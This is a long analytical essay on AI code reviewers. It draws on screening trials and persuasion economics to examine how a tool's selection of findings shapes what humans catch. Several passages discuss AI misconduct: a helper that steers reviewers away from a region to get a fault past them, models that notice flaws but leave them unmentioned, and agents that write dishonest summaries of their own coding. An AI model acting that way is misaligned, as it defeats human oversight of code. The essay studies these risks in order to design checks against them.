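The best-supported lesson for code review is that the number of human readers can depend on risk. Meta adds a reviewer to its riskiest changes, much as MASAI added a second reader for high scores, and MASAI suggests that assigning readers this way can save work without missing more. One radiologist still read every low-risk examination in MASAI, so the trial does not support merging low-risk changes that nobody has read.

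An AI reviewer could also present evidence without a verdict. For the discount bug, it could show the documentation next to the condition that contradicts it and let the reviewer notice the mismatch. Jain and colleagues tested whether evidence improves judgment, but they gave each rater only one sentence to judge, so their experiment didn't measure whether people shown evidence keep searching elsewhere. The laboratory search experiments are closer to that question, and they suggest that a review with no findings deserves as much study as one with misplaced findings.

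A radiologist can look over a whole mammogram, but a code reviewer may read every changed line and still lack the information needed to recognise a fault. Many of the bugs in CRBugBench weren't visible in the diff, so a second person who reads only that diff may miss them too. Programmers can also adapt their code to the software that checks it, whereas tumours don't adapt to detection software.

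Follow-up is also harder for code. Screening programmes can link each woman's mammogram to a later diagnosis, but a code fault may never cause a visible failure, or nobody may trace the failure to the change that introduced the fault. The Linux kernel's "Fixes:" tags and Meta's outage investigations are a partial equivalent of interval cancers. Meta's automated system has already reviewed five times as many changes as MASAI had women, so the company could run a randomised trial on MASAI's scale.

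## What economic theory says about choosing what a reviewer sees

Screening software and AI reviewers both select evidence for someone who can't examine all of it. Economists have built mathematical models of this situation, in which a sender decides what information to provide and a receiver uses it to make a decision. In code review, the sender could be the author of a change, an AI reviewer or the company that sells one, and the receiver is the person who approves the change. The models can't predict the size of an effect in a real team, but they help distinguish selection that benefits the receiver from selection that does harm.

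### Persuasion without false statements

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain the basic model with a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this rate. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly.

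Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an imperfect one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then gets 60 incriminating reports, knows that half of them are about guilty people, and convicts all 60. The judge does so even knowing exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

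The judge gains nothing from this evidence. The 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals add up to 70 correct verdicts, the same number the judge would get by acquitting everyone without a hearing.

An AI agent that chooses its own tests could do the same to a code reviewer. Suppose 30% of its changes are sound, and the reviewer approves any change that is at least as likely to be sound as faulty. If all the sound changes and three-sevenths of the faulty ones pass the tests, the reviewer will approve 60% of the changes, even though every test report is true.

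Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can generally gain in this way if the receiver wouldn't otherwise do what the sender wants and a little bad news wouldn't change the decision. The prosecutor loses nothing from the 40 reports that clear a defendant, because the judge would have acquitted those people anyway. A code reviewer, by contrast, might approve a change unread when only about 2 in 1,000 changes cause an outage, as at Meta. An author who wants approval then has nothing to gain from more evidence and only needs the reviewer not to look where the change has a fault.

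### When withholding information helps

The judge in this example can take in any amount of evidence without effort. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, drop that assumption and also assume that the sender wants the receiver to decide well. The sender chooses how much information to make available, and the receiver chooses what to take in from it, weighing the benefit against the effort. The sender cares about the decision but not about the receiver's effort, much as a company may want its reviewers to find every fault without caring how tiring the search is.

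They prove that full disclosure is best in every such situation if and only if the world can be in only two states, such as "this change is faulty" and "this change is sound". With more than two states, the sender should hold something back in some situations, though full disclosure can still be best in many others.

The proof for one issue works because the receiver's belief is a single number, the probability of a fault. Attention moves this number towards 0 or 1, and withholding information limits how far it can move. If the sender removes the limit, the belief may move further or stop at the same place, but the receiver has nothing else to learn about instead. The receiver therefore never ends up knowing less when the sender provides more information.

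When a change has several issues, a reviewer may look into one instead of another. Suppose a change has a confusing variable name and a possible security flaw. A reviewer who sees comments on both may deal with the name, feel that the review has been worthwhile, and decide that the flaw isn't worth another half hour. Without the comment on the name, the reviewer might spend that half hour on the flaw.

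The result depends on the sender ignoring the receiver's effort. If the sender counted that effort too, the two would want the same thing, and the sender could disclose everything and let the receiver choose what to ignore. For the receiver, full disclosure is always at least as good as any restriction. An AI reviewer that hides trivial findings so that people work harder on serious ones may therefore benefit the company but leave the human reviewers worse off.

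*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) works out exactly what a sender should hold back in an example with three states. A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can answer with any number from −1 to 1 and scores 4 minus the squared error. The student's effort is *κ* times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after studying, so the same change in beliefs takes more effort when *κ* is higher.

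Learning to tell true from false takes as much effort as learning to tell true from uncertain. But the first changes the student's answer by 2 and the second by only 1, so with squared errors the first is four times as valuable. A student who has access to everything therefore stops separating uncertain from the other two once *κ* passes 0.5, but keeps separating true from false until *κ* reaches 2. The table gives the average scores that follow from the model if the three answers are equally common.

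| Cost of attention (*κ*) | Teacher's best policy | Score with that policy | Score with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Disclose everything | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.7 | Downplay: present about 14% of the true and false questions as uncertain | 3.91 | 3.78 |
| 1.0 | Exaggerate: present every uncertain question as false (or every one as true) | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| 1.8 | Exaggerate: present 79% of the uncertain questions as false and the rest as true (or the reverse) | 3.79 | 3.78 |
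| 2.5 | Disclose nothing | 3.33 | 3.33 |

With full disclosure at a cost of 0.7, the student learns only which way each answer leans and responds ⅔ or −⅔ to every question. Downplaying makes the "uncertain" label slightly less informative and so easier to absorb, so the student is just willing to learn all three labels. The student then gets about 9% of the questions wrong by a full point and the rest exactly right.

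As attention becomes harder for the student, the teacher would have to downplay more and more questions to keep the student's interest. If the answers are equally common, the teacher's best policy once *κ* reaches about 0.86 is to drop the "uncertain" label and use only "true" and "false". The student then makes more mistakes, but they are smaller.

The teacher isn't deceiving the student in the model, because the student knows the teacher's policy and allows for it. A tool that labelled 14% of its serious findings "unclear" without telling anyone would be deceptive, and probably dangerous. A more acceptable way to exaggerate would be to use two severity levels instead of three and explain what each covers. The gains in the table shrink quickly, from 0.13 points at a cost of 0.7 to 0.02 at 1.8. A teacher who misjudged the student's cost of attention could easily do worse than one who disclosed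 everything.

*Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) studies a yes-or-no decision, which is closer to approving a change. Each case has a value for how good or bad a "yes" would be, and the stakes are higher the further this value is from zero. The receiver's effort goes into deciphering the sender's message. Even a sender with the same preferences as the receiver should generally not disclose everything. The best policy is to describe low-stakes cases in full but give intermediate and high-stakes cases the same message. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes this as making a definite recommendation when the right decision is clear-cut and otherwise letting receivers learn for themselves.

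A reader who knew the exact stakes would study the most serious cases closely and the moderately serious ones less. If both carry the same label, the reader has a reason to study both closely, and total attention rises. An AI reviewer that applied this idea would put the same "do not merge" label on everything from a bad bug to the loss of customers' data, and give longer explanations only for borderline findings. Many teams would find that odd, and nobody seems to have tested it on code reviewers.

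### Two regions and time to read one

A simpler example shows how much the selector's goal matters. A reviewer has time to read only one of two regions of a change. Region A has a 30% chance of containing a fault that would do 1 unit of harm, perhaps a misaligned button. Region B has a 10% chance of containing a fault that would do 10 units of harm, perhaps a payment that goes through twice. The reviewer always notices a fault in the region they read. The selector uses these figures to direct the reviewer to one region.

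Reading A prevents 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units of harm on average, and reading B prevents 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. A helper designed to minimise harm therefore points to B, while one rewarded for each confirmed finding points to A. Over 1,000 such changes, the two helpers would have these results.

| | Helper points to A | Helper points to B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 300 | 100 |
| Precision | 30% | 10% |
| Harm avoided | 300 | 1,000 |
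| Harm from missed faults | 1,000 | 300 |

The helper that points to A has three times the precision and finds three times as many faults. It would score better on almost every measure that companies publish about their tools, yet it leaves more than three times as much harm in the code. Its advice is accurate, since region A is more likely to contain a fault.

A reviewer can check the helper's findings by reading region A, and will confirm a fault there 30% of the time. But the reviewer can't tell whether A was the right region to read without knowing something about B, which they had no time to read. The helper could therefore accumulate confirmed findings for years without anyone testing its choice of regions.

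A reviewer who knows that B handles payments and A handles buttons can still work out that A is the better choice only if B's chance of a fault is below 3%. The reviewer can overrule the helper if it reports both probabilities, or if the reviewer knows that it counts findings and ignores how much harm each would do. But a reviewer who thinks the helper is designed to minimise harm will follow its recommendation and review A.

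A helper trying to get a fault in B past the reviewer would also point to A. The reviewer can't tell from a single recommendation whether the cause is sabotage or a badly chosen reward.

In this example, the helper's silence about B is not a form of attention management. Bloedel and Segal (2019) point out in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that full disclosure is always best if the sender is well-meaning and the receiver has a fixed capacity for information, because the receiver can ignore whatever isn't useful. Withholding helps only when receivers also choose how much total effort to make. Here the reviewer always reads exactly one region, so a helper that stated both probabilities and both costs would do as well as one that pointed to B. Real reviewers fall between these two cases, since they have deadlines but can also give up early or stay late.

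In Bloedel and Segal's model, a sender whose aims differ from the receiver's may provide detailed information, rather than withhold it, about the cases in which the two disagree, because an inattentive receiver will then make more mistakes. A long, accurate account of forty harmless edits could affect a reviewer in much the same way.

A sender can have reason to bias what it reveals even if its aims aren't hostile. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) models a platform that wants to hold its users' attention. In this model, the platform's measure of engagement determines both the direction and the size of the bias in what it tells them. Its best strategy is to send rare but highly informative signals, so that users remain about as uncertain as they were at the start until one arrives. A code review tool would have a similar incentive if a company judged it by how much time people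 spent in it.

Busy readers also have some power over a sender, because they can stop reading. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a sender who always wants a "yes" and a receiver who has to make an effort to see the evidence. The sender's best policy often reveals bad cases accurately and lumps the good ones together. Under this kind of policy, the sender provides more information when paying attention takes a little effort than when it takes none, because nobody makes an effort to read something uninformative. Coverity's customers had this kind of power when they dismissed a tool whose first few warnings were wrong. But the threat of dismissal works only against faults that readers notice, so it gives a vendor a reason to avoid false alarms and much less reason to worry about a fault in region B that nobody read.

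Some selection is unavoidable because, even without a tool, alphabetical file order and the author's description partly determine what a reviewer looks at. The useful questions about any selector are what its objective is and how much of its choice the reviewer can check. The objective has to be right if nobody can check the choice, but a bad objective does limited damage if the reviewer can easily see what was passed over.

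### How well the assumptions fit code review

These models assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants. The judge knows that prosecutors want convictions and discounts their evidence accordingly. A human reviewer rarely knows what an AI reviewer's developers rewarded in training, and the developers may not know exactly what the model learned from those rewards.

The models also assume commitment, meaning that the sender commits to a policy in advance and the receiver knows what it is. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases in which something outside the sender enforces the policy. American prosecutors have to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A static analyser with published rules is fairly close to this, since anyone can look up what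 it checks. A language model is further away because its vendor can change the model or the prompt at any time. On CRBugBench, changing the prompt changed how many real bugs some models reported.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results still hold if the sender can hide some findings, provided that the receiver knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the sender reports. A judge who knows that the prosecutor ordered a DNA test but hears nothing about the result will assume that it weakened the prosecution's case. This reasoning doesn't apply to a silent AI reviewer because people usually can't tell why a hunk has no comment, as with static analysers.

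Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can't gain more from any other form of communication, with or without commitment, than in their model, so 60 convictions is the most the prosecutor could get from this judge. Even well-meaning senders lose out when they can't commit. In the 2019 version of Bloedel and Segal's model, such a sender has a reason to exaggerate the stakes so that the receiver pays attention. The receiver sees through this, and the sender can then communicate at most whether "yes" or "no" is better. Similarly, if an AI reviewer labels every finding "critical", the label soon means only that the tool has found something.

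*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the intermediate case. In one of its examples, a central bank publishes a report that a political leader wants to use to encourage investment. With some probability the report follows the official method. Otherwise the leader decides what it says, and the reader can't tell which has happened. The situation is similar when an AI reviewer usually follows its instructions but sometimes accepts the author's description of the code, as in the Selenium task.

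The theory's weakest assumption is probably that the reader is rational. The limit of 60 convictions holds only for a judge who draws the right conclusion from every report. A judge who took the prosecutor's word at face value could convict all 100. People do seem to manage the basic model with one sender. Wu and Ye tested it in the laboratory in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* and report strong support for it. Senders chose noisy signals, and receivers followed their suggestions. But that task is much easier than a code review, where the reader has to work out what a missing comment means. In the mammogram experiments, people missed more cancers on unmarked images in one type of search, which suggests that some readers take a missing mark as a sign that all is well.

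The models therefore somewhat idealize the reader. Selection can lead a perfectly rational judge who fully knows the prosecutor's motives to convict 30 innocent people, so a tired reviewer who doesn't know what a tool rewards is unlikely to be better protected.

### When a second sender helps

Courts deal with one-sided prosecutors by giving the accused a lawyer. Suppose the defence can also order any investigation and wants as few convictions as possible. If the prosecutor's investigation would lead to 60 of the 100 defendants being convicted, the defence can order a perfect one and reduce that to 30. If there would otherwise be fewer than 30 convictions, the prosecutor would order the perfect investigation. Convictions therefore settle at 30, as they would under full information, although neither side wants the truth for its own sake.

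Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition can increase or reduce what the receiver learns. They identify a condition under which competing senders are certain to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, regardless of their preferences. Roughly, each sender must be able to bring about any more informative outcome alone, whatever the others do. The defence lawyer meets this condition because nothing limits which investigations the defence can order. Under this condition, any sender who wants the receiver to know more can make that happen, so an outcome lasts only if no sender wants to reveal more.

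In the two-region example, a second helper rewarded for preventing serious faults would recommend B. The reviewer would then have conflicting recommendations and a reason to ask each helper for its figures. A reviewer who knows how likely a fault is in each region, and how serious it would be, can easily choose B.

A second tool that is also rewarded for each confirmed finding would point to A again. The two tools' agreement might well make the reviewer more confident without giving them a better reason to be. The value of a second tool depends on whether it has a different objective, and buying it from another company doesn't ensure that.

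The second sender also has to be able to see what the first one leaves out. According to *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), much of the existing work assumes that all the senders observe the same underlying truth. But two AI reviewers that run on the same language model may both miss the fault in region B, and no reward will get them to report a fault they haven't noticed.

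An opponent that is too weak can even make things worse. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) models two senders that send only true reports and can influence the receiver only through how often they report. For example, a receiver wants to know whether a system is working or failing, and believes the latest report until a new one arrives. An optimistic sender reports quickly when the system is working and slowly when it is failing, so the receiver goes on believing the system is working after it has failed. The sender's total reporting capacity is limited, and it still has to report some failures, or the receiver will stop listening and assume the system is failing.

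In one example, a system switches between working and failing about once an hour in each direction. The receiver gains 1.5 times as much from correctly believing that it is failing as from correctly believing that it is working. An optimistic sender can make up to 2 reports an hour and, if unopposed, leads the receiver to believe that the system is working 68% of the time, although the true figure is 50%. If a pessimistic sender then reports failures at a rate of 0.5 an hour, the 68% rises to 71%, because the optimist no longer has to report any failures to keep the receiver's trust and can use all its capacity for good news. The pessimist has to report about 0.6 failures an hour just to undo this increase. If it reports 2 an hour, the figure falls to 50%, and the receiver is clearly better off than with no reports at all.

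The pessimist should therefore either report as much as it can or report nothing, depending on its capacity. The same kind of damage might occur in code review if a second tool reports only some of the faults it finds. If those are just enough to keep people trusting the reviews as a whole, the first tool can report fewer faults without losing that trust.

Competition can also fail because disclosure is costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* includes a case where extra senders leave the receiver worse off for this reason. In a team with three AI reviewers, each vendor might skip an expensive test, hoping that another will run it.

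Limited attention can make competition more useful, at least when senders compete to be chosen. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2019) model two senders who each decide how much to reveal about their own product, and a receiver who picks one product. If studying a product takes enough effort, the receiver wants to study only one. A sender that holds back information gains nothing, because the receiver can study the other product instead and choose just as well. Both senders may then provide as much information as the receiver would want. If studying takes little or no effort, full disclosure by both is no longer stable.

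This model would fit a team that asks two AI agents to fix the same bug and merges the better patch. It doesn't fit two tools commenting on one change, since the reviewer isn't choosing between the tools, and information about region A from one tool doesn't replace information about region B. More rivals should help when patches compete. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that when similar senders compete to be chosen, each reveals more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure when the number is very large. However, that model leaves out the attention needed to review each patch, which makes a large number of patches for one bug impractical.

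In a laboratory experiment by Wu and Ye, two competing senders who revealed information in turn revealed more in total than a single sender did, and the first sender relied less on noisy signals. This is encouraging for the use of two AI reviewers, but the receivers in the experiment had very little to read. A second AI reviewer adds its own comments to a change, and a human reviewer who already found the first set too long may skim both.

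## Skewed selection by AI reviewers and ways to check it

An AI reviewer may fail to flag a faulty hunk because it can't detect the fault, because its training or instructions favour other findings, or because it recognises the fault but doesn't report it. Each cause needs a different remedy. Rewording a prompt can restore findings that an instruction suppressed, but it won't help a model find a fault that depends on a rule it never learned.

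### Faults the tool can't detect

Some faults are hard to see without running the program. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method in which one model criticises another's answers in words. The criticism raised scores on competition mathematics by 63.3 percentage points but lowered scores on programming problems by 28 to 64 points. According to the paper, the critic couldn't run code, so it missed errors that appear only at run time, such as a number growing too large for its allotted memory. This probably explains only part of the drop, because missing errors would have left the scores unchanged. The critic's comments presumably also broke some working programs.

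Many newer AI reviewers can run code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding agent, Codex. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole repository and could run code.

Running the code doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't know what the right result would be. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and had Claude review each function five times. Claude always found the bugs in five functions with textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule. In five other functions, which broke a convention of some trade, it found three of the bugs every time and a fourth, in a calculation of start-up shares, four times out of five. It never found the fifth bug, where the code interpolated interest rates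 between two dates linearly, although bond markets use a logarithmic scale. In all five reviews of that function, Claude criticized the sorting of the input instead and declared the function correct.

Zietsman had to run this test twice because the functions' descriptions at first stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. This suggests an easy remedy, which is to write down a team's conventions where the reviewer will read them. They have to be written accurately, though, because models in CRBugBench sometimes accepted a misleading description.

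### Review by the same or a similar model

A gap in a reviewing model's knowledge matters more if the same model wrote the code, because whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to overlook it. A second reader helps only to the extent that it misses different faults. If the author and reviewer each overlook 40% of possible faults, 16% get past both when their misses are independent, but 40% do when they overlook the same ones.

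Zietsman summarises several studies that found models make overlapping errors. In one, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen had groups of models vote on candidate programs. The models tended to agree on plausible wrong answers, and the vote discarded correct ones that only a minority favoured. Another study found that errors in model-written tests were tightly clustered, while human errors varied widely. But none of the studies counted the errors two models share when one reviews the other's code with nothing else to check it against.

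Zietsman's third experiment compared four reviewers on five more planted bugs, again with five attempts each. Amazon Q ran on a version of Claude, so the four reviewers came from only three model families.

| What the function should do | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set an aircraft's fuel reserve | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Assign a time to the right gas-trading day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
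| Check the order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Validate a ship's registration number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The reserve times for jets and piston aircraft were swapped in the fuel function, and every Claude review described the swapped values as the correct international rule. AI reviewers can also depend on accidental clues. Amazon Q caught the gas-trading bug in all five attempts until Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at it.

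This is weak evidence about correlated errors. Five attempts on one function mostly repeat the same result, so the sample is effectively five bugs. Claude found three of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95% for the share it would find. Zietsman also chose bugs that were likely to be obscure and, most importantly, planted them. They show what Claude doesn't know, but they aren't mistakes Claude made when writing code. A reviewer from the same family might be especially prone to miss those mistakes. A better test would collect bugs that several models wrote by accident and have every model review all of them.

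OpenAI has data closer to this, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex and 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But a fault that both the writer and the reviewer miss produces no comment, so it can't affect either percentage. The same post reports that the reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human code than in Codex's, and that its results on Codex's code worsened faster when it had less computation. Even this test can't detect a blind spot shared by successive versions of the reviewer, because the known bugs came from comments by an earlier OpenAI reviewer.

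In a small case study, *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, Stone (2026) reports that Claude, reviewing code that Claude had written in a separate session, missed defects that other companies' models caught. But it was also the only reviewer to catch six other defects, including some of the most serious. The worry about shared blind spots is reasonable, but none of these studies measured how large the effect is in code review.

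### Findings that makers and users favour

There is much better evidence that companies deliberately shape what their reviewers report. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI, like Coverity, knowingly accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want each finding to have a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

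Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20 through distraction, and catching an ordinary bug saves two hours. A finding is then worth reporting if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would take 200 hours to fix, perhaps because customers have paid twice, the threshold falls to 0.25%. A comment on a typo that saves five minutes is never worth making, because checking it takes 10.

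A reviewer that followed the formula closely would therefore report some very doubtful warnings about severe faults, and most of these would be false alarms. A reviewer trained to keep precision high for every kind of fault would drop them. The formula is a sensible target, but it is hard to apply without a good estimate of the harm each fault would do. Trębacz and colleagues describe their balance as "an opinionated guess", and users can adjust it with their own instructions. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses while training models to write code, which should catch as many mistakes as possible even if they raise more false alarms.

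Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a reviewer that also filters its findings. Several agents look for different kinds of problem, and a further step discards candidates that seem to be false positives. By default, the tool focuses on bugs that would break a product in use. Teams can cap the number of minor comments or list paths and branches where the tool should report nothing, and the documentation suggests including machine-written branches. People can rate each comment thumbs up or thumbs down, and Anthropic uses the counts to tune the reviewer. Because people can rate only the comments the tool makes, the ratings can help Anthropic reduce annoying comments but not find the problems the tool missed.

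Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports an average of 7.5 issues on the company's own pull requests of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50 lines. The tool therefore reported fewer than 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. The averages don't show whether this is because large changes contain more routine code or because the tool finds or reports a smaller share of their faults.

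Users can suppress findings unintentionally. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a model told to be conservative or to report only severe issues may investigate as thoroughly as before, find bugs, and then leave out those it considers below that threshold. Older models followed such instructions less strictly, so a prompt that worked well with them may hide real bugs after an upgrade.

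CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, offers this as its working explanation for a drop in critical findings from 35 to 29 when it tested Opus 4.8. The explanation doesn't fit the other results very well. Major findings fell from 119 to 81, but minor findings and nitpicks roughly doubled, and a model holding back unimportant findings should have reported fewer of those. Opus 4.8 may have found similar bugs and rated them less severe, and the drop from 35 to 29 could also be chance. CodeRabbit says conservative wording suppresses Opus 5's findings too, but in CRBugBench a prompt that asked for everything helped Opus 4.8 and hardly changed Opus 5's recall@5.

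A failure in filtering can remove every finding. Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* describes a run in which the company's AI reviewer raised ten findings and delivered none. The component that rated severity had broken and labelled every finding "medium", and the next step let through only those rated "high". The user got an empty review, which looked the same as one that had found no problems.

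As a remedy, Anthropic's guide recommends asking the model for every issue it finds, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, and filtering the list in a separate step. Although the guide doesn't mention it, a team that keeps the full list can also look through the discarded findings and count how many were real, which it couldn't do if the model had never reported them.

Passing the whole list on would also cause problems. In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), an AI reviewer examined 15 patches that had passed all their tests and raised issues with 8 of them, mostly requests for more tests. Another agent then acted on the comments and broke one of the patches.

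### Faults a model recognises but doesn't report

A model that recognised faults but failed to mention them when asked for all the problems would be more worrying than one that left out a bug because the prompt told it to. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI were the first to measure whether models do this, mainly using summaries of short texts. They trained each model on human examples to write a summary, judge with a yes or no whether a summary has a flaw, and write a critique that points out a flaw. They then had the model write two summaries of the same text and chose between them in two ways.

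1. They kept the summary that the model's yes-or-no judgment rated as less likely to be flawed.
2. The model wrote a critique of each summary, a person rated how valid and severe the critique was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less damaging one.

If selecting summaries by the model's yes-or-no judgments gives better results than selecting them by its critiques, the critiques leave out some of the model's information about flaws. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap for summaries, about the same size in weaker and stronger models, and for a logic puzzle in which the model has to satisfy a list of conditions. Critiques did better than the judgments for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading test.

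The gap for summaries doesn't prove that the models had identified particular flaws and withheld them. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might recognise a careless writer's style and correctly guess that the summary is flawed without knowing where. The comparison also favours the critiques somewhat, because a model can offer a criticism it has little confidence in and let the person judge it, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one. The researchers had trained the models to imitate human critiques, which gave them no obvious incentive to hide anything. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes only that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate".

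Later figures come mostly from companies and measure something slightly different. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it acknowledged that models sometimes claim progress on thin evidence, and said early testers found Opus 4.8 more likely to point out uncertainties in its work. Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in code pass without comment. That could happen because a model notices more flaws or because it mentions more of the ones it notices, so the figure doesn't separately measure flaws that a model notices but doesn't mention.

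Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 65.2% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 4.6%. That is a very large improvement if the test resembles ordinary work. But the test apparently concerns an agent's account of its own coding, and an agent may have different reasons to hide its own failures than to ignore a fault in someone else's change. A single rate also doesn't distinguish summaries that omit a known problem from those that make a false claim.

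None of these figures measures how often an AI code reviewer recognises a fault in a change but leaves it out of its review. Researchers could test this by asking the model about each unflagged hunk separately after the review. They would have to include sound hunks, because a model may find something wrong with any code if asked. If it reported a fault in 40 of 100 faulty hunks and 30 of 100 sound ones, only about 10 of the 40 reports would be good evidence that it could tell them apart. Even those might be faults it noticed only because the question made it look again. Researchers could check this by reading its reasoning from the original review, though that reasoning may not record everything that influenced the result.

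### Adding another reader

The simplest check on a tool's selection is for a person to read the change before seeing the tool's findings. Untrained people searching mammograms missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing the marks, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment with planted bugs in code. The summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues suggests why the order might matter. People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people without help, but they found only about a third of those flaws themselves, which was about half as many as unaided people found. As with the GPT-4 code reviews, this doesn't prove that they searched less.

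The critiques still helped. OpenAI found that when people had written summaries to be subtly misleading, readers with critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without them. A team that made everyone read unaided first would lose some of this benefit if reviewers didn't have time to read the critiques afterwards. In the Microsoft survey, 47% of developers reported an increase in how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, so a full unaided reading is probably realistic only for a sample of changes or the riskiest ones.

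A second AI reviewer from a different developer takes less human time. Stone studied a software team that sent its code to between two and four models and had a person reconcile the results. Across 18 pieces of work, mostly code, the reviewers found 154 confirmed issues. Of these, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model, and no model found more than 64% of the issues in the work it reviewed.

Stone reports that one provider covers 33.6% of the issues on average and two cover 57.1%. These figures exaggerate the gain from adding a second provider, because they count an issue as missed even if the provider never reviewed the work containing it. Kimi, for example, reviewed work containing only 100 of the 154 issues. Stone's figures for pairs of models that reviewed the same work are a better guide. GPT-5.5 and Qwen together found 67 issues, including 30 that both found. The total is 38% more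 than the 48.5 that each model found on average. In the other three large pairings, the increase was 48% to 51%.

An increase of 40% or 50% would still be well worth having. But the team never ran the same model twice on identical code, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using a model from a different developer and how much from having another review. The models found almost all of the confirmed issues, so the list leaves out any fault that they all missed. Claude also drafted the judgments of which findings were real, although a person reviewed them and checked the important ones against the code.

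Zietsman's results illustrate both possibilities. Gemini caught the swapped fuel reserves that the other models missed, but no model caught the error in the diagnosis codes. Stone counted what the models found but did not measure what people did with the combined list. As with competing senders, a second tool adds most when it has a different objective. Two tools designed to raise few false alarms may both drop the same doubtful but serious warning.

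### A statement of what the tool didn't examine

Human reviewers could allocate their time better if each AI review listed which files the agent never opened, which kinds of problem it was instructed to ignore, and how many findings a filter removed. Anthropic's tool already does some of this. It gives a run that fails or times out a different title from one that finds nothing, which avoids part of the ambiguity that Kodus described. Its documentation also suggests that a review with too many minor comments should include a count of those it left out.

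The program that runs the agent should list the unopened files from its own records, since a language model may misreport what it did. This list can show which files the agent skipped, but not whether it examined the others well. In CRBugBench, the agents nearly always opened the file with the bug but still often missed the bug.

Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers read such statements or search the listed code more carefully. Reviewers might also assume that unlisted code is safe, which would make crowding out worse. An experiment could plant one fault in a file that the statement lists and another in a file that the tool opened, then compare how often reviewers find each fault with and without the statement.

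### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people rather than code. Independent auditors choose a piece of work at a company that develops advanced AI and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. The work might be a new dataset, a change to how the company trains a model, or an experiment made up of hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

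The audit is like an oral examination. The team must show that it thoroughly understands the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and that it knows the main findings well. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody responsible understands each important part. The auditors don't expect anyone to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field knows. If the team fails, it must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases.

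This kind of audit addresses skewed selection indirectly. The auditors choose the topic after the work is done, so a team that had read only what its AI reviewer flagged might be unable to answer their questions. But a person can understand a design well and still miss a fault in one line, and an audit of a contribution with hundreds of pull requests can cover only a little of the code. The audit is a better test of whether anyone understands the work well enough to review it than of whether the review found the faults.

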